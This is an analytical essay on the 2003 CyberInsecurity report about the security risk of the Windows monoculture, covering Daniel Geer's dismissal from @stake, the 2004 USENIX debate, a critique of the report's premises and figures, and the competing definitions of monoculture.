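# The software monoculture debate: the 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance, its critics, and what the arguments imply for reliance on a few AI models

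## The 2003 report and the firing of Daniel Geer

The software monoculture debate is a dispute among computer security specialists over how dangerous it is for most computers to run the same software. A software monoculture is, roughly, a population of computers so many of which run the same software that one flaw exposes most of them. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a single crop planted over a wide area. The debate took its present shape in September 2003, when seven security experts published a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows and the lead author, Daniel Geer, promptly lost his job. Critics replied that uniform systems are easier to set up and repair, and that a mixture of products would cost a lot and add little safety. The dispute remains unsettled, and it has returned with foundation models, the large AI models on which companies build many different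 applications.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using it. When the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, a change that removes the mistake, but a patch protects only the machines where someone installs it. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer, typically by running an exploit on one machine, then using that machine to reach others with the same vulnerability. Journalists in 2003 used "worm" and "virus" more or less interchangeably.

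The Nimda worm of 2001 could enter a Windows machine through any of five separate vulnerabilities, according to *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the report that started the dispute. Slammer followed in January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software. The worm reached a large majority of the vulnerable machines before people could react, according to Panko's *Slammer* (2003), even though Microsoft had been offering a patch it called "critical" for six months. Blaster and SoBig, both aimed at Windows, followed in August. *CyberInsecurity* cited an estimate by mi2g, a London security firm, that SoBig alone had done nearly $30 billion of damage. Such estimates are imprecise, but they added to real alarm about these attacks, and the report came out the following month.

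Windows was also close to universal, with 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, according to the market researcher IDC. *Fired or Resigned?* (Mark, 2003) reported that the new Department of Homeland Security had signed a five-year, $90 million contract in July 2003 for Windows to serve its 140,000 employees. Anyone who thought uniformity was dangerous could now describe it as a danger to the government.

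### Seven authors and a trade group

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, written by seven security specialists, appeared on 24 September 2003. Daniel Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He had a doctorate in biostatistics and had run technical development for Project Athena, the MIT project that produced the Kerberos log-in system. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who wrote prolifically about security for general readers, was chief technology officer of Counterpane Internet Security. Charles Pfleeger had written a standard university textbook on computer security. Rebecca Bace had led the first major research programme on intrusion detection at the US National Security Agency, and John Quarterman had founded a company that mapped Internet traffic. Perry Metzger, an independent consultant, had worked on the design of Internet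 security protocols. Only Peter Gutmann, of the University of Auckland, had a university post.

They argued that flaws shared by nearly every desktop computer let an attack spread from one victim to the next, and that governments should force more variety on the market. Schneier told the trade weekly eWeek that researchers had been making this point for ten years, and had also made it after the Morris worm, an early Internet worm of 1988 (Fisher, 2003, *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*). This time, a group of well-known people was making the argument to legislators.

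The report's publisher, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the authors that audience but also a problem, because it was already an opponent of Microsoft. CCIA is a Washington trade group whose members then included Microsoft's competitors Sun Microsystems and Oracle. It had supported the antitrust cases against Microsoft in the United States and Europe, and in February 2003 it had filed its own complaint about Windows XP with the European Commission. In its introduction to the report, CCIA accused Microsoft of making its software more complex to shut out competitors illegally, but also said that it and the authors had "arrived at their conclusions independently". CCIA launched the report at its annual gathering in Washington. Udell (2003), a technology columnist, reproduced the programme in *Monoculture on the Potomac*. It listed a panel on the report at 3:30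 p.m., followed by a reception and dinner aboard the former presidential yacht. Udell agreed that the Microsoft monoculture was a security risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory".

The Associated Press story *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism* (Bridis, 2003) describes the report as "funded by" CCIA, the trade group that published it, but gives no source. In Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003), Geer, speaking before the news of his dismissal broke, called the report a "personal initiative" of its seven authors, without money from CCIA or anyone else. Edward Black, CCIA's president, said in the same article that the authors had done the work on their own and then approached CCIA because it could publicise the result in Washington. Geer's later account agrees with Black's: he went to CCIA because he wanted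 a large trade body that could reach the press. The denials are consistent with one another and no published evidence supports the claim of funding, so it is more likely that the seven wrote the report unpaid and then chose a publisher with a large stake in the conclusion.

Computerworld's reporter thought that choice might have undermined the authors' independence, and opponents used it against them. Americans for Technology Leadership, a lobby group with Microsoft among its ten founding members, accused CCIA of using fear to "line the pockets of a handful of large companies". Microsoft also belonged to the Computing Technology Industry Association, a trade association that attacked the report.

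In November 2004 Microsoft (2004) announced a settlement under which CCIA withdrew its European complaint and gave up its part in the court cases on both continents. Microsoft paid CCIA $19.75 million. The Register (2004), citing the Financial Times, reported that $9.75 million of this went to Black personally, with the approval of CCIA's board. After this, CCIA can't reasonably be treated as a disinterested advocate for computer security. The authors' motives are a separate matter, and they had finished writing more than a year before the settlement.

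### The dismissal

@stake had examined some of Microsoft's software designs for security problems and, according to Computerworld, earned a large share of its income from Microsoft.

On the morning of Wednesday 24 September the authors held a conference call with reporters. Geer gave his title at @stake and said that the opinions in the paper were his own, not his employer's; most of the others made similar disclaimers. The next day @stake put out a short statement, which E-Commerce Times quoted at length. It said that Geer was no longer associated with the company as of Tuesday, that @stake had not approved his part in the report, and that the report's values and opinions were "not in line with @stake's views". The company also wanted any use of his title corrected. At first @stake would not say whether Geer had resigned. On Friday he told the Boston Herald, "I was forced out."

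Accounts of when @stake fired Geer conflict. If his last day was Tuesday 23 September, he had already left the company when he spoke to the press as one of its officers on Wednesday morning. Geer told Fitzgerald (2003), in *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing*, that he learned of his dismissal on Wednesday. Somebody familiar with the case told Bridis that @stake's executives fired him by telephone on Thursday morning. Computerworld's sources said that @stake fired him after publication and made the firing retroactive to put more distance between itself and the report. That would explain most of the discrepancies. Geer told eWeek the following Monday that "the intersection of all of those statements is the null set". *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003) gives the fullest account of his side.

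A second discrepancy, over when @stake learned of the paper, matters more. @stake officials told eWeek that they had not known about it until it was published. But Sean Sundwall, a Microsoft spokesman, told Fitzgerald that @stake had contacted Microsoft late on Tuesday night, the eve of publication, to express disappointment in the report and to say that Geer did not speak for the firm. @stake's spokeswoman, Lona Therrien, said she knew nothing about that. The two accounts are unlikely to both be right. If Sundwall's is, somebody at @stake knew about the report before it was published and contacted Microsoft, its client, to reassure it.

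@stake officially denied any connection between Microsoft's business and Geer's departure. But an @stake official, speaking anonymously to Computerworld, confirmed that Geer had been fired and said that, as a corporate officer, he should have known Microsoft was a client. The official called it a matter of "ethics and respect for clients" and said the report's content was not the issue. This account contradicts the company's denial and is the closest thing to an explanation from inside @stake.

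Microsoft denied any part in the decision, both then and later, and @stake backed the denial. No reporter on the story produced a witness or a document to the contrary. Geer told eWeek that whether Microsoft had a hand in it "will be forever impossible to ascertain". He and his friends suspected that a company so powerful might not have needed to ask, and Schneier, who sat on @stake's advisory board, took the same view. Nobody can confirm or refute this suspicion, because influence that requires no message leaves no trace. The anonymous official's remark does support a weaker claim, that @stake's managers had their client in mind when they acted, but not the claim that Microsoft asked them to act.

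@stake's complaint had some basis. In December Geer, by then chief scientist at Verdasys, a security start-up, acknowledged to Messmer (2003), in *Oh Dan Geer, where art thou?*, that he had not exactly briefed @stake on what he was going to say about Microsoft. A chief technology officer who publicly attacks a major client, under his company title and without warning his colleagues, could expect trouble at many firms. Geer said he did this sort of thing all the time. He saw his job as being far enough ahead of the field to make a small company look like a leader, and until then the managers had congratulated him on it.

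### What the firing bears on

Although @stake had dismissed Geer, it accepted a good part of what he had written. Chris Wysopal, its director of research and development, told Computerworld that week that the company did not dispute the basic premise that technological diversity carries less security risk than uniformity. It objected to the way the authors had positioned the report, which he found "a bit one-sided", and to many of their conclusions. He told eWeek that diversity was part of "defense in depth", the practice of layering several protections.

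*Firing Spurs Unease* (Fisher, 2003) reported concern among other researchers and security experts that the affair could make it difficult for them to speak their minds on important topics. Schneier told Bridis of a "huge chilling effect", saying that experts the authors had approached supported the report privately but could not take part publicly. Geer said that he had asked nine academics to sign and that all of them had found it "too hot for their position", because tenure protected their speech but not their research funding. But one of the nine, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, told eWeek that he had stayed out for other reasons. He had read drafts, and he was then an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft. The other eight remain anonymous. Rubin was nonetheless appalled at the firing and called for a "huge outcry".

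The academics had declined before Geer was fired, so the firing could not have caused their refusals. The refusals suggest that people in the field were already careful about Microsoft, and the firing gave them a concrete reason to stay careful. The publisher of the magazines CIO and CSO similarly refused to sell CCIA a mailing to 140,000 subscribers, because the material was "too sensitive" and, a spokeswoman said, rather one-sided. Microsoft advertised heavily in CIO, but again, outsiders can only guess whether that influenced the publisher.

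When many of the people competent to judge a dominant supplier's product earn their living from that supplier, or hope to, their silence is poor evidence that they see nothing wrong. A reader should know who pays a consultant before giving weight to his opinion. The same applies to people who depend on the supplier's rivals, so CCIA's role deserves as much suspicion as @stake's.

The firing has no bearing on whether a software monoculture is dangerous. Jim Hurley, an analyst at Aberdeen Group, told E-Commerce Times that the biological model behind the report was "a crock of garbage", but he also said that, from what he had read, the firing made @stake look as if it could be bought.

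The firing did bring the report a larger audience. Marcus Ranum, a security consultant and the report's best-known independent critic, remarked that the story "would barely be news" had @stake not fired Geer. Schneier compared the effect to that of a church boycott on a film. The Associated Press' *Expert* (2004) reports both remarks, along with some signs that the idea was spreading. At a congressional hearing in October 2003, members questioned the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture, and he said that his department would probably use more Linux and Unix as a precaution. The National Science Foundation gave $750,000 to two researchers, Mike Reiter and Stephanie Forrest, to study ways of varying software automatically.

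### The debate of 2004 and the later exchange

The two sides met in person on 30 June 2004 in a Boston hotel, at the annual technical conference of USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. USENIX's press release, *Renowned Experts Debate Information Security Risks of an Operating System Monoculture* (2004), billed it as the first such meeting. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief trustworthy computing strategist and a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, argued against Geer. Rubin moderated, and Metzger and Ranum asked questions from the audience.

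The audience was largely sympathetic to Geer, a former president of USENIX. Fisher (2004), in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, describes a standing-room-only crowd in shirts with Linux logos. A few hundred system administrators and engineers attended, and Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*, wrote that about two-thirds favoured more diversity.

Rubin asked each speaker to state his position in one sentence and took a show of hands on both positions before and after the debate. Geer said that monoculture is a danger to security. Charney said that the remedy Geer and his allies proposed would do little, if anything, to make anyone safer. Before the debate, most people raised their hands for Geer and only a few for Charney. Afterwards, Geer had fewer supporters and Charney had more, but Geer kept a clear majority. The best account of the vote is *Monoculture Debate*, a post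 by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

The poll is worth little as a verdict, given who was in the audience. Its wording is more interesting, because the two statements do not contradict each other, and Felten raised his hand for both each time. In a comment under the post, Geer complained that Charney had in effect conceded the scheduled question, whether an operating system monoculture is a threat, and had moved the argument to whether Geer had an alternative. Geer was right that Charney had changed the question, but a government or company deciding what to buy also needs to know whether there is an alternative.

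The main texts of the exchange, in order of date:

- 2003: Marcus Ranum answered the report in an essay on his own website.
- 2003: Geer and Aucsmith (2003), in *Monoculture*, restated the case and replied to it in the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy, David Aucsmith writing from Microsoft's side.
- 30 June 2004: Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, gave the text of his speeches against Charney at USENIX.
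- 30 October 2007: Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, of Cornell University, led a workshop on monoculture for the US Air Force, whose findings appeared the next year in Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*.
- 2009: Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, brought their analysis to the readers of IEEE Security & Privacy.
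- 2010: Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, returned to the subject in the magazine Information Security, with a companion piece by Ranum.

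## The report's argument, premise by premise

The Boston debate separated two questions: whether a monoculture is dangerous, and whether the proposed cure would help. In the 2003 report, Geer and colleagues ran these two questions together with several others, including complaints about how Microsoft did business. They did not number their premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced societies depend on networked computers for electricity, food distribution, banking, emergency services and nearly everything else.
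2. Only two kinds of computer attack can threaten a whole society: an attack on a unique and indispensable system, and an attack that spreads by itself from each machine to the next.
3. Spare copies of a system protect against random faults, but not against a flaw that all the copies share. Only a mixture of different systems protects against that.
4. Windows runs on 94 to 97 percent of desktop computers.
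5. Microsoft locks customers in by binding its programs tightly together, which makes the software more complex and therefore more flawed.
6. Patching cannot keep up with the flaws.

They concluded that governments must break the monoculture, through regulation and through their own purchasing.

Hardly anyone disputed the dependence on computers. In *CCIA Microsoft report* (2003), a three-part reply on the news site ZDNet, software engineer John Carroll instead questioned how likely a catastrophe was. He wrote that terrorists had never attacked computer infrastructure, and that utilities were too cautious to run a nuclear plant on a mass-market operating system. The report had already argued that nobody should have to wait for deaths before dealing with a risk this large. That is a fair reason to act early, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend, and the report doesn't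 estimate the probability of a national failure.

### Why spare machines do not help

Geer and colleagues set aside attacks on unique targets, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, because a society can identify these machines and pay to guard them. Geer gave more examples of such targets in "Monopoly Considered Harmful", his half of *Monoculture*: the approach radars at Reagan National Airport, the GPS satellites, and Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks. He worried instead about cascade failure, in which each compromised machine attacks others. A worm spreads most easily when all machines are alike, because it only has to locate the next one.

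Engineers usually protect a service by duplicating it. Suppose three servers each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all three fail on the same day is one in a million. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw all three share. The chance of losing all three is then about 1 percent, and it would be about the same with three hundred servers. If the servers run different systems, the attacker needs a separate exploit for each system, and some servers will probably keep working. This reasoning is the best part of the report, and it is sound as long as the different systems have different flaws.

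But "only" is too strong, because a firewall that keeps a worm away from a machine also protects it against a shared flaw, as does a patch installed in time. Aucsmith, answering Geer in the same magazine feature, argued that computing already had variety where it was useful, in antivirus programs and firewalls, while standard interfaces kept it efficient. He compared computers to living things, which have varied defences but much the same basic biochemistry. He also pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save money, although a single design defect could then ground every aircraft. But people search Windows for flaws that would let them bring down every copy at once, which nobody does with airliners.

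Geer's essay also contains an argument that the report only touches on. He wrote that the constant noise of amateur attacks hides professional attackers, who can wait for a worm like Nimda to leave a back door (a hidden way in) on the machines it infects, and then send in their own programs. The machines only need to be similar enough to catch the worm, after which the attacker can treat them as identical. The tactic is plausible, but Geer wrote "real data shows" four times without citing any data, so readers can't check from the essay whether, for example, attackers were exploiting new flaws sooner than before.

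Geer called every attack outside his two categories "a private tragedy", which leaves out espionage. *The Case of Microsoft* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) applies the monoculture argument to a Chinese attack on US government IT services, arguing that attackers find it easier to break into familiar, identical systems than to keep up with a varied and changing market. The harm was a data leak, which requires neither a worm nor the loss of an indispensable machine. Identical systems may therefore matter to national security in more ways than Geer allowed.

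IDC's 94 percent figure for Windows' market share counted only American consumer sales, while the 97 percent figure was an estimate of worldwide share by OneStat.com, an online research firm. Neither measures Windows' share at power companies, banks or government offices, where the authors most wanted governments to act. Both figures also combine all versions of Windows. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray found in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* that Windows 98 had inherited most of the early vulnerabilities of Windows 95, but that most of those known in Windows XP were its own. A single flaw could therefore expose far fewer than 94 percent of desktops, though it could still expose a great many.

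### Lock-in, complexity and patches

A large program consists of modules that exchange data through interfaces. Geer and colleagues used "tight integration" to mean interfaces so complex, undocumented and inaccessible that Microsoft could change them at will and competitors could not use them. Customers whose documents open properly only in Office have to stay with Office, and usually with Windows too. The people they exchange documents with are in the same position, so each user's files make it harder for the others to switch.

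"CyberInsecurity" argues that lock-in makes software less secure by making it more complex. A defender has to block every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works, and nobody can foresee all the attacks on a system that nobody fully understands. The report adds that programmers give less thought to security in modules that they expect to communicate only "to friends", meaning other modules from the same company. As evidence that Microsoft had a choice, it cites Apple, which built its Safari browser around a general-purpose library that was easy to replace and could still reuse the parts elsewhere.

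Carroll, a programmer, replied that Microsoft built Windows from components using a well-understood standard called COM, so the people maintaining Internet Explorer probably never had to read the code for the rest of Windows. Microsoft also documented its interfaces extensively, he wrote, and kept old ones working for years. He was probably right that calling them "undocumented" was too sweeping. But separate source code does not stop a flaw in one component from exposing every program that uses it. The report's example was a flaw in the Windows phone dialer, a utility that could have been part of Internet Explorer, Outlook or any other program that went online. On lock-in, Carroll asked where customers were not locked in, since Linux programs don't run on a Mac either. He conceded that extra features leave more room for flaws. His better point was that most people want a browser and a media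 player anyway, and would reject a leaner, safer system.

The authors also feared that Microsoft would use security features to make it harder for customers to leave. The company was then planning a "trusted computing" system, code-named Palladium, that would use strong cryptography to control which programs could communicate. The authors imagined a version of Outlook that would connect only to Microsoft's own mail server. Carroll replied that a mail server closed to untrusted software would be safer. Both arguments could be right, because fewer attacks would get in, but any that did could spread to even more machines running the same software.

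Geer and colleagues counted 39 mandatory patches from Microsoft by 16 September 2003. They thought that ordinary users had given up trying to keep pace because they did not understand the patches, and that operators of critical systems had given up because they could not risk a hasty change. Unpatched flaws therefore piled up, and a skilled attacker could combine several of them in one worm. The Slammer worm succeeded even though a patch was available, which is good evidence that people leave patches uninstalled. Automatic updating has since eased this problem for many users.

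The report also makes a stronger claim, that Windows had become so complex that fixing one flaw tended to create another. It cites work by Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman at IBM for the general principle but gives no rate for Windows, and whether patching can succeed depends on that rate. If every ten fixes introduce two new flaws, eliminating an initial 100 flaws and the new ones takes about 125 fixes. Patching becomes futile only when each fix introduces at least one new flaw on average, and nothing in the report shows that Microsoft had reached that point.

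### The monoculture claim and the monopoly claim

The report makes two claims throughout. The monoculture claim is that a society is in danger when one flaw can expose most of its computers, whoever makes the software. The monopoly claim is that Microsoft's control of the market, and how it kept that control, made its software worse and stopped customers from leaving.

The report ends by stating that its comments would apply to "any entity with similar dominance". Geer, a co-author, went further in an interview quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*: "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad." An all-Linux world would be a monoculture without a monopolist, since anybody may copy Linux and sell it. A monopoly without a monoculture is also possible, because a monopolist could deliberately vary the copies of its program.

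In public, though, the report's supporters usually presented the two claims as one. Edward Black of CCIA told Datamation that the combination of flaws and monopoly made the problem so large. Geer likewise told eWeek that a "combination of factors" was to blame, namely the dominance of Windows and its insecurity.

The two claims depend on different premises:

| Premise | Monoculture claim | Monopoly claim |
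|---|---|---|
| Society depends on networked computers | Needed | Needed only to show that the harm is national |
| Cascading attacks are a national threat | Needed | Not needed |
| Redundancy fails against a shared flaw | Needed | Not needed |
| Windows dominates the desktop | Needed, or some other product in its place | Needed |
| Lock-in makes software more complex and flawed | Not needed | Needed |
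| Patching cannot keep up | Needed only in part: some flaws must stay open long enough for an attack | Needed only as evidence of poor quality |

Unlike the monoculture claim, the monopoly claim also requires Microsoft's software to be worse than its competitors', or worse than it would have been under competition.

Udell endorsed a commentary in The Register that separated the two claims in much this way. It argued that a monoculture with a sound basic design need not suffer cascade failures, and that whether its owner was getting rich by stifling diversity was "a different argument". The first point is too hopeful, because a worm needs only one serious flaw and nobody knows how to write a large operating system without any. But the commentary was right to treat the business practices separately. For instance, when Microsoft delayed products to improve their security, the report called the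 delay an admission of monopoly power, because only a monopolist can get away with shipping late. Carroll objected that most software companies ship late and that the complaint had little to do with security.

Geer's remark about Linux also fits badly with the report's estimate that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. If that estimate is right, moving everyone to one of the others would have removed more than 90 percent of the flaws, which is a long way from "just as bad". The remark can be literally true only if one flaw is enough for disaster, but then the number of flaws hardly matters and most of the criticism of Microsoft's engineering is irrelevant. Fewer flaws would probably give attackers fewer opportunities and make serious worms less frequent, but a worm that did get loose in a monoculture could spread just as far.

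### Checking the figures

Several of the report's calculations are wrong or rest on very little:

| Quantity | Figure in the report | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of computing power on the Internet, growing 2.7 times a year | 10 months | 8.4 months |
| Yearly growth in the network's value under Reed's law, with 50 percent more computers | 2.8 times | No fixed factor |
| Yearly growth in Windows NT's complexity, with code up 35 percent | 80 percent | 82 percent |
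| Yearly growth in Internet Explorer's complexity, with code up 220 percent | 380 percent | 924 percent |
| Flaws in Windows relative to competitors, with 4 to 6 times the code | 15 to 35 times | 16 to 36 times, if the square rule holds |
| Average gap between patches, with 39 by 16 September | 6 days | 6.6 days |

The report's error about computing power is harmless. Geer and colleagues assumed that the number of connected computers grew by 50 percent a year and that the power available for a given price doubled every 18 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.59 a year. Multiplied together, these rates give a factor of 2.4 a year, which doubles total computing power in a little under ten months. The report's doubling time is therefore about right, and its factor of 2.7 is probably the mistake.

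The report's use of Reed's law is worse. The report tries to show how fast the value of communication on the Internet was growing, and with it the harm from hostile communication. It starts with Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to N², where N is the number of users, because the number of possible pairs grows about that fast. With 50 percent more users, the value rises by a factor of 1.5², or about 2.3. Under Reed's law, the value is proportional to 2ᴺ, the number of possible groups, and the report calculates the increase as 2^1.5, or 2.8. But when N grows to 1.5N, the value rises by a factor of 2^(0.5N), which depends on the initial number of users. For ten users the factor is 32, and for a hundred it is about a thousand trillion. It equals 2.8 only on a network of three users. The correct calculation doesn't support the argument either, since nobody thinks the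 Internet becomes a thousand trillion times more valuable, or more dangerous, in a year.

The report applies its rule that complexity grows as the square of code size inconsistently. Code that grows by 35 percent becomes 1.35 times as large, and the report correctly squares 1.35 for Windows NT. Code that grows by 220 percent becomes 3.2 times as large, but the report squares 2.2 for Internet Explorer. Either Internet Explorer's code was growing by 120 percent a year, or its complexity was growing far faster than the report states.

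The rule itself matters more than these slips. The report says that experts in software quality "often describe" complexity as proportional to the square of code volume, but it names none of them. A footnote remarks that Microsoft seems aware of the problem and cites *The Physicist* (Brand, 1995), a Wired interview with Nathan Myhrvold, who then ran Microsoft's Advanced Technology Group. Myhrvold told Stewart Brand that the programming language Basic had grown from 4,000 lines of code to perhaps half a million, and Word from 27,000 to about 2 million. He did not mention a square rule or give growth rates for Windows NT or Internet Explorer. The report's NT figure probably comes from one of his later talks, since The Register reported in 1998 that he had put NT's growth at 34 percent a year.

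A square rule might hold because a program with n modules has n(n−1)/2 pairs of modules, so doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might interfere with each other. But programmers divide software into modules to prevent such interference. If each module deals with only a few others, the number of interactions grows roughly in proportion to the program's size. The square is the worst case, in which any module can affect any other. Applying it to Windows assumes that Microsoft had divided Windows badly, which is what the report was trying to prove.

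They called the claim that Windows had 4 to 6 times as much code as its competitors a "consensus" estimate, but the ratio varies widely with what one counts. Alhazmi and colleagues put Windows XP at 40 million lines. Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, counted over 30 million in Red Hat Linux 7.1, released the same year, which makes Windows only about a third larger. But Red Hat's package included many applications that Microsoft sold separately or did not make. The Linux kernel, the core of the system, had only about 2.4 million lines, and by that measure Windows was more than 16 times as large.

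Counts of known vulnerabilities give the square rule little support. Alhazmi and colleagues compared five versions of Windows, using data from January 2005. Windows XP had 2.7 times as much code as Windows 95, so the rule predicts about 7 times as many vulnerabilities. XP actually had 88 known vulnerabilities to Windows 95's 50, or 1.8 times as many. XP was still young, and its total had reached 173 by June 2006 (Colorado State University, 2006), but that is only 3.5 times the Windows 95 figure. Windows 2000 was more than twice the size of Windows NT 4.0 and had slightly fewer known vulnerabilities, 170 against 179. NT 4.0 was almost the same size as Windows 95 but had over three times as many. Alhazmi and colleagues suggested that NT had more because it was a server system, with more code open to outside access and probably more thorough testing.

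The figures for Linux are even further from the report's estimate. By June 2006 researchers knew of 250 vulnerabilities in Windows 2000 and 117 in Red Hat Linux 6.2. Windows had about twice as many in about twice as much code, far fewer than the 15 to 35 times as many that the report's estimate implied. One pair of systems can't establish a rule, and these counts include only known vulnerabilities. Alhazmi and colleagues noted that people have more reason to look for flaws in widely installed software, but that should have inflated the Windows count, so it is unlikely to explain why the gap was so small. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, made a cruder comparison at the time. He told clients that 16 of the previous year's 29 advisories from CERT, which issued public warnings about serious flaws, involved Linux or other open-source software.

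The monoculture claim still holds after these corrections. The only figure it uses from the report is Microsoft's market share, and a rough value is enough. The growth rates were there to convey urgency. The corrections do weaken the monopoly claim. It is still reasonable to think that tangled modules and unneeded features add flaws, and Microsoft was certainly issuing a lot of patches, but the report gives no sound basis for saying how much worse Microsoft's software was than anyone else's.

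### The remedies

Geer and colleagues thought that governments would have to impose the changes. Their main proposals were:

- **A cap on market share.** No operating system should make up more than 50 percent of the installed base in a government or a critical industry.
- **Published interfaces.** Microsoft should publish specifications for the main components of Windows and Office, help others to develop alternatives that would fit in their place, and work out future interfaces with other companies, much as Internet engineers agree on protocols.
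- **Office on other platforms.** Microsoft should have to support Office, Internet Explorer and its server and development software on many operating systems. One version of the idea would forbid it to release Office for Windows until equivalent versions for Linux and the Mac were ready. Another would have it document and standardise the protocols of Exchange, its mail server, so that others could write replacements.
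- **Liability.** Users harmed by security flaws should be able to sue. Where a monoculture persists because of lock-in, the company responsible for the lock-in should bear the cost of failure, through insurance, bonds or penalties.

The report rejected splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, which a US judge had ordered in 2000 before an appeals court overturned the order. It argued that a split would create two monopolies instead of one and leave users just as alike and just as locked in. The report thus treated monopoly and monoculture as separate problems, rejecting the best-known remedy for the first because it would do nothing about the second. Carroll nevertheless used the split to suggest what the report's programme might cost. He cited an estimate by the economist Stan Liebowitz that a break-up would have cost up to $300 billion over three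 years, and expected compulsory diversity to cost much more. The estimate is for a measure that the report opposed, and Carroll gave no calculation for the measures it favoured.

Only the cap acts on the monoculture directly. Published interfaces and a portable Office would make it easier for customers to leave Windows, but if they chose to stay, the shared risk would not change. This is why the report calls a total prohibition of monoculture the trunk of the tree and other measures its branches. Critics found this proposal the hardest to take seriously. Stephen Crandall, who taught information technology at Myers University in Cleveland, asked "Who is going to enforce it?" in MCPmag's *Does Microsoft's "Monopoly" Threaten Computing?* (2003), a question the report does not answer. Updegrove (2003), writing on a blog about technical standards, preferred to set open standards that would make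 diversity easier and more profitable, even for the dominant companies, and "then just stand back".

The wording of the cap also leaves open whether each organization must run more than one operating system. Gartenberg warned that a business running several takes on the security problems of all of them. But a limit on a whole industry doesn't require any single company to run two systems. Half the banks could use only Windows and the other half something else. Government departments could divide the same way. The report contains no calculation of how much protection a cap at half would give.

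Carroll raised an objection that is harder to answer. Geer and colleagues wrote that risk was growing fastest among unsophisticated users at the edges of the network, yet their cap applied to governments and critical industries. Carroll asked whether shops would have to alternate the kinds of computers they sold to customers. Geer and colleagues could reply that the cap was meant to keep essential services running while home computers failed. But they also wrote that systems without any Microsoft software suffer when Windows machines become infected, so a power company that had moved half its computers to Linux would still be exposed to problems from its customers' PCs.

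## What counts as a software monoculture

A regulator enforcing a 50 percent cap on any one operating system would have to decide which computers count as the same. Geer and colleagues spent little time on this question. They described a monoculture as a computing environment of "Windows and almost nothing else", and assumed that nearly all networked computers were similar enough to share each other's vulnerabilities. Marcus Ranum attacked that assumption before the end of 2003, and the argument that followed produced several competing definitions of monoculture.

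### Ranum's objection and Schneier's concession

Ranum argued that there was no monoculture because Windows machines differ too much from one another. The security of his own computer depended on its particular mix of settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise known attacks. He would have accepted the word only if every machine ran the same programs with the same security policy, antivirus product and patch level, which he was sure would never happen. Geer quoted the passage in his Boston speech to answer it, but Ranum was not persuaded. In *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, a message to a mailing list about firewalls, Ranum (2005) called the whole concept of monoculture in software "ridiculous".

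Others had similar doubts. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) objected that "essentially the same software" has to cover a program's various versions and configurations. The industry analyst RedMonk questioned whether the desktop was a monoculture at all in *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003), a reply to the report and to a similar one from the research firm Gartner. It accepted that the versions of Windows share vulnerabilities, but noted that users' experiences varied even with an attack as serious as Blaster.

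In 2010 Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, conceded that computers running the same software can differ in ways that protect some of them from an attack. He listed this first among three flaws in the original case. The other two were the cost of running several systems and the limited variety that two or three products provide. His example was the Storm worm, which by his figures reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or 1 percent at most. The rest escaped because of updated antivirus software, locked-down networks and other local differences.

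Storm is a poor test because it spread mainly through e-mails that tricked people into opening an attachment, so its reach depended partly on how many people fell for the trick. Blaster spread without tricking anyone, and it infected more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. That was still a small minority of the several hundred million Windows machines then in use, so Blaster also supports Schneier's conclusion.

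But patches and antivirus signatures protect mostly against known attacks. Geer pointed out in Boston that every global outbreak until then had used a publicly known flaw. Against an unknown flaw, two machines with different patch levels may be equally defenceless, and only differences in things like firewalls and settings still help. The low infection rates that reassured Schneier came from attacks that defenders had some warning of.

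### Geer's threshold

Geer replied that Ranum had confused monoculture with cloning. He said a monoculture means going above "a critical threshold of common vulnerability", which people may recognise only after crossing it. This was a retreat from some of his own language, since a few months earlier, in *Monoculture*, he had blamed the "identicality" of Windows machines. But the original report had required only that machines be "sufficiently alike", so Ranum was refuting a stricter claim than the report had made.

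Geer gave no figure for the threshold. In the same speech he mentioned herd immunity, the principle that a disease cannot spread once enough of a population is immune, and this suggests a way to calculate one. Suppose each infected machine tries *r* random addresses a second for *T* seconds before someone cleans it. If a fraction *p* of all addresses lead to a machine the worm can infect, each infected machine will at first infect about *r* × *T* × *p* others. The outbreak grows if that number is above one, so the threshold is *p* = 1/(*rT*). An infected machine that tries 1,000 addresses a second for an hour makes 3.6 million attempts. The Internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses in 2004, so about 1,200 vulnerable machines would have been enough to sustain the outbreak.

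That is far below any cap a government might set. The threshold depends on how fast the worm spreads and how fast people clean their machines, as well as on what software they run. The differences Ranum describes also matter, since every firewall that stops the worm lowers *p*.

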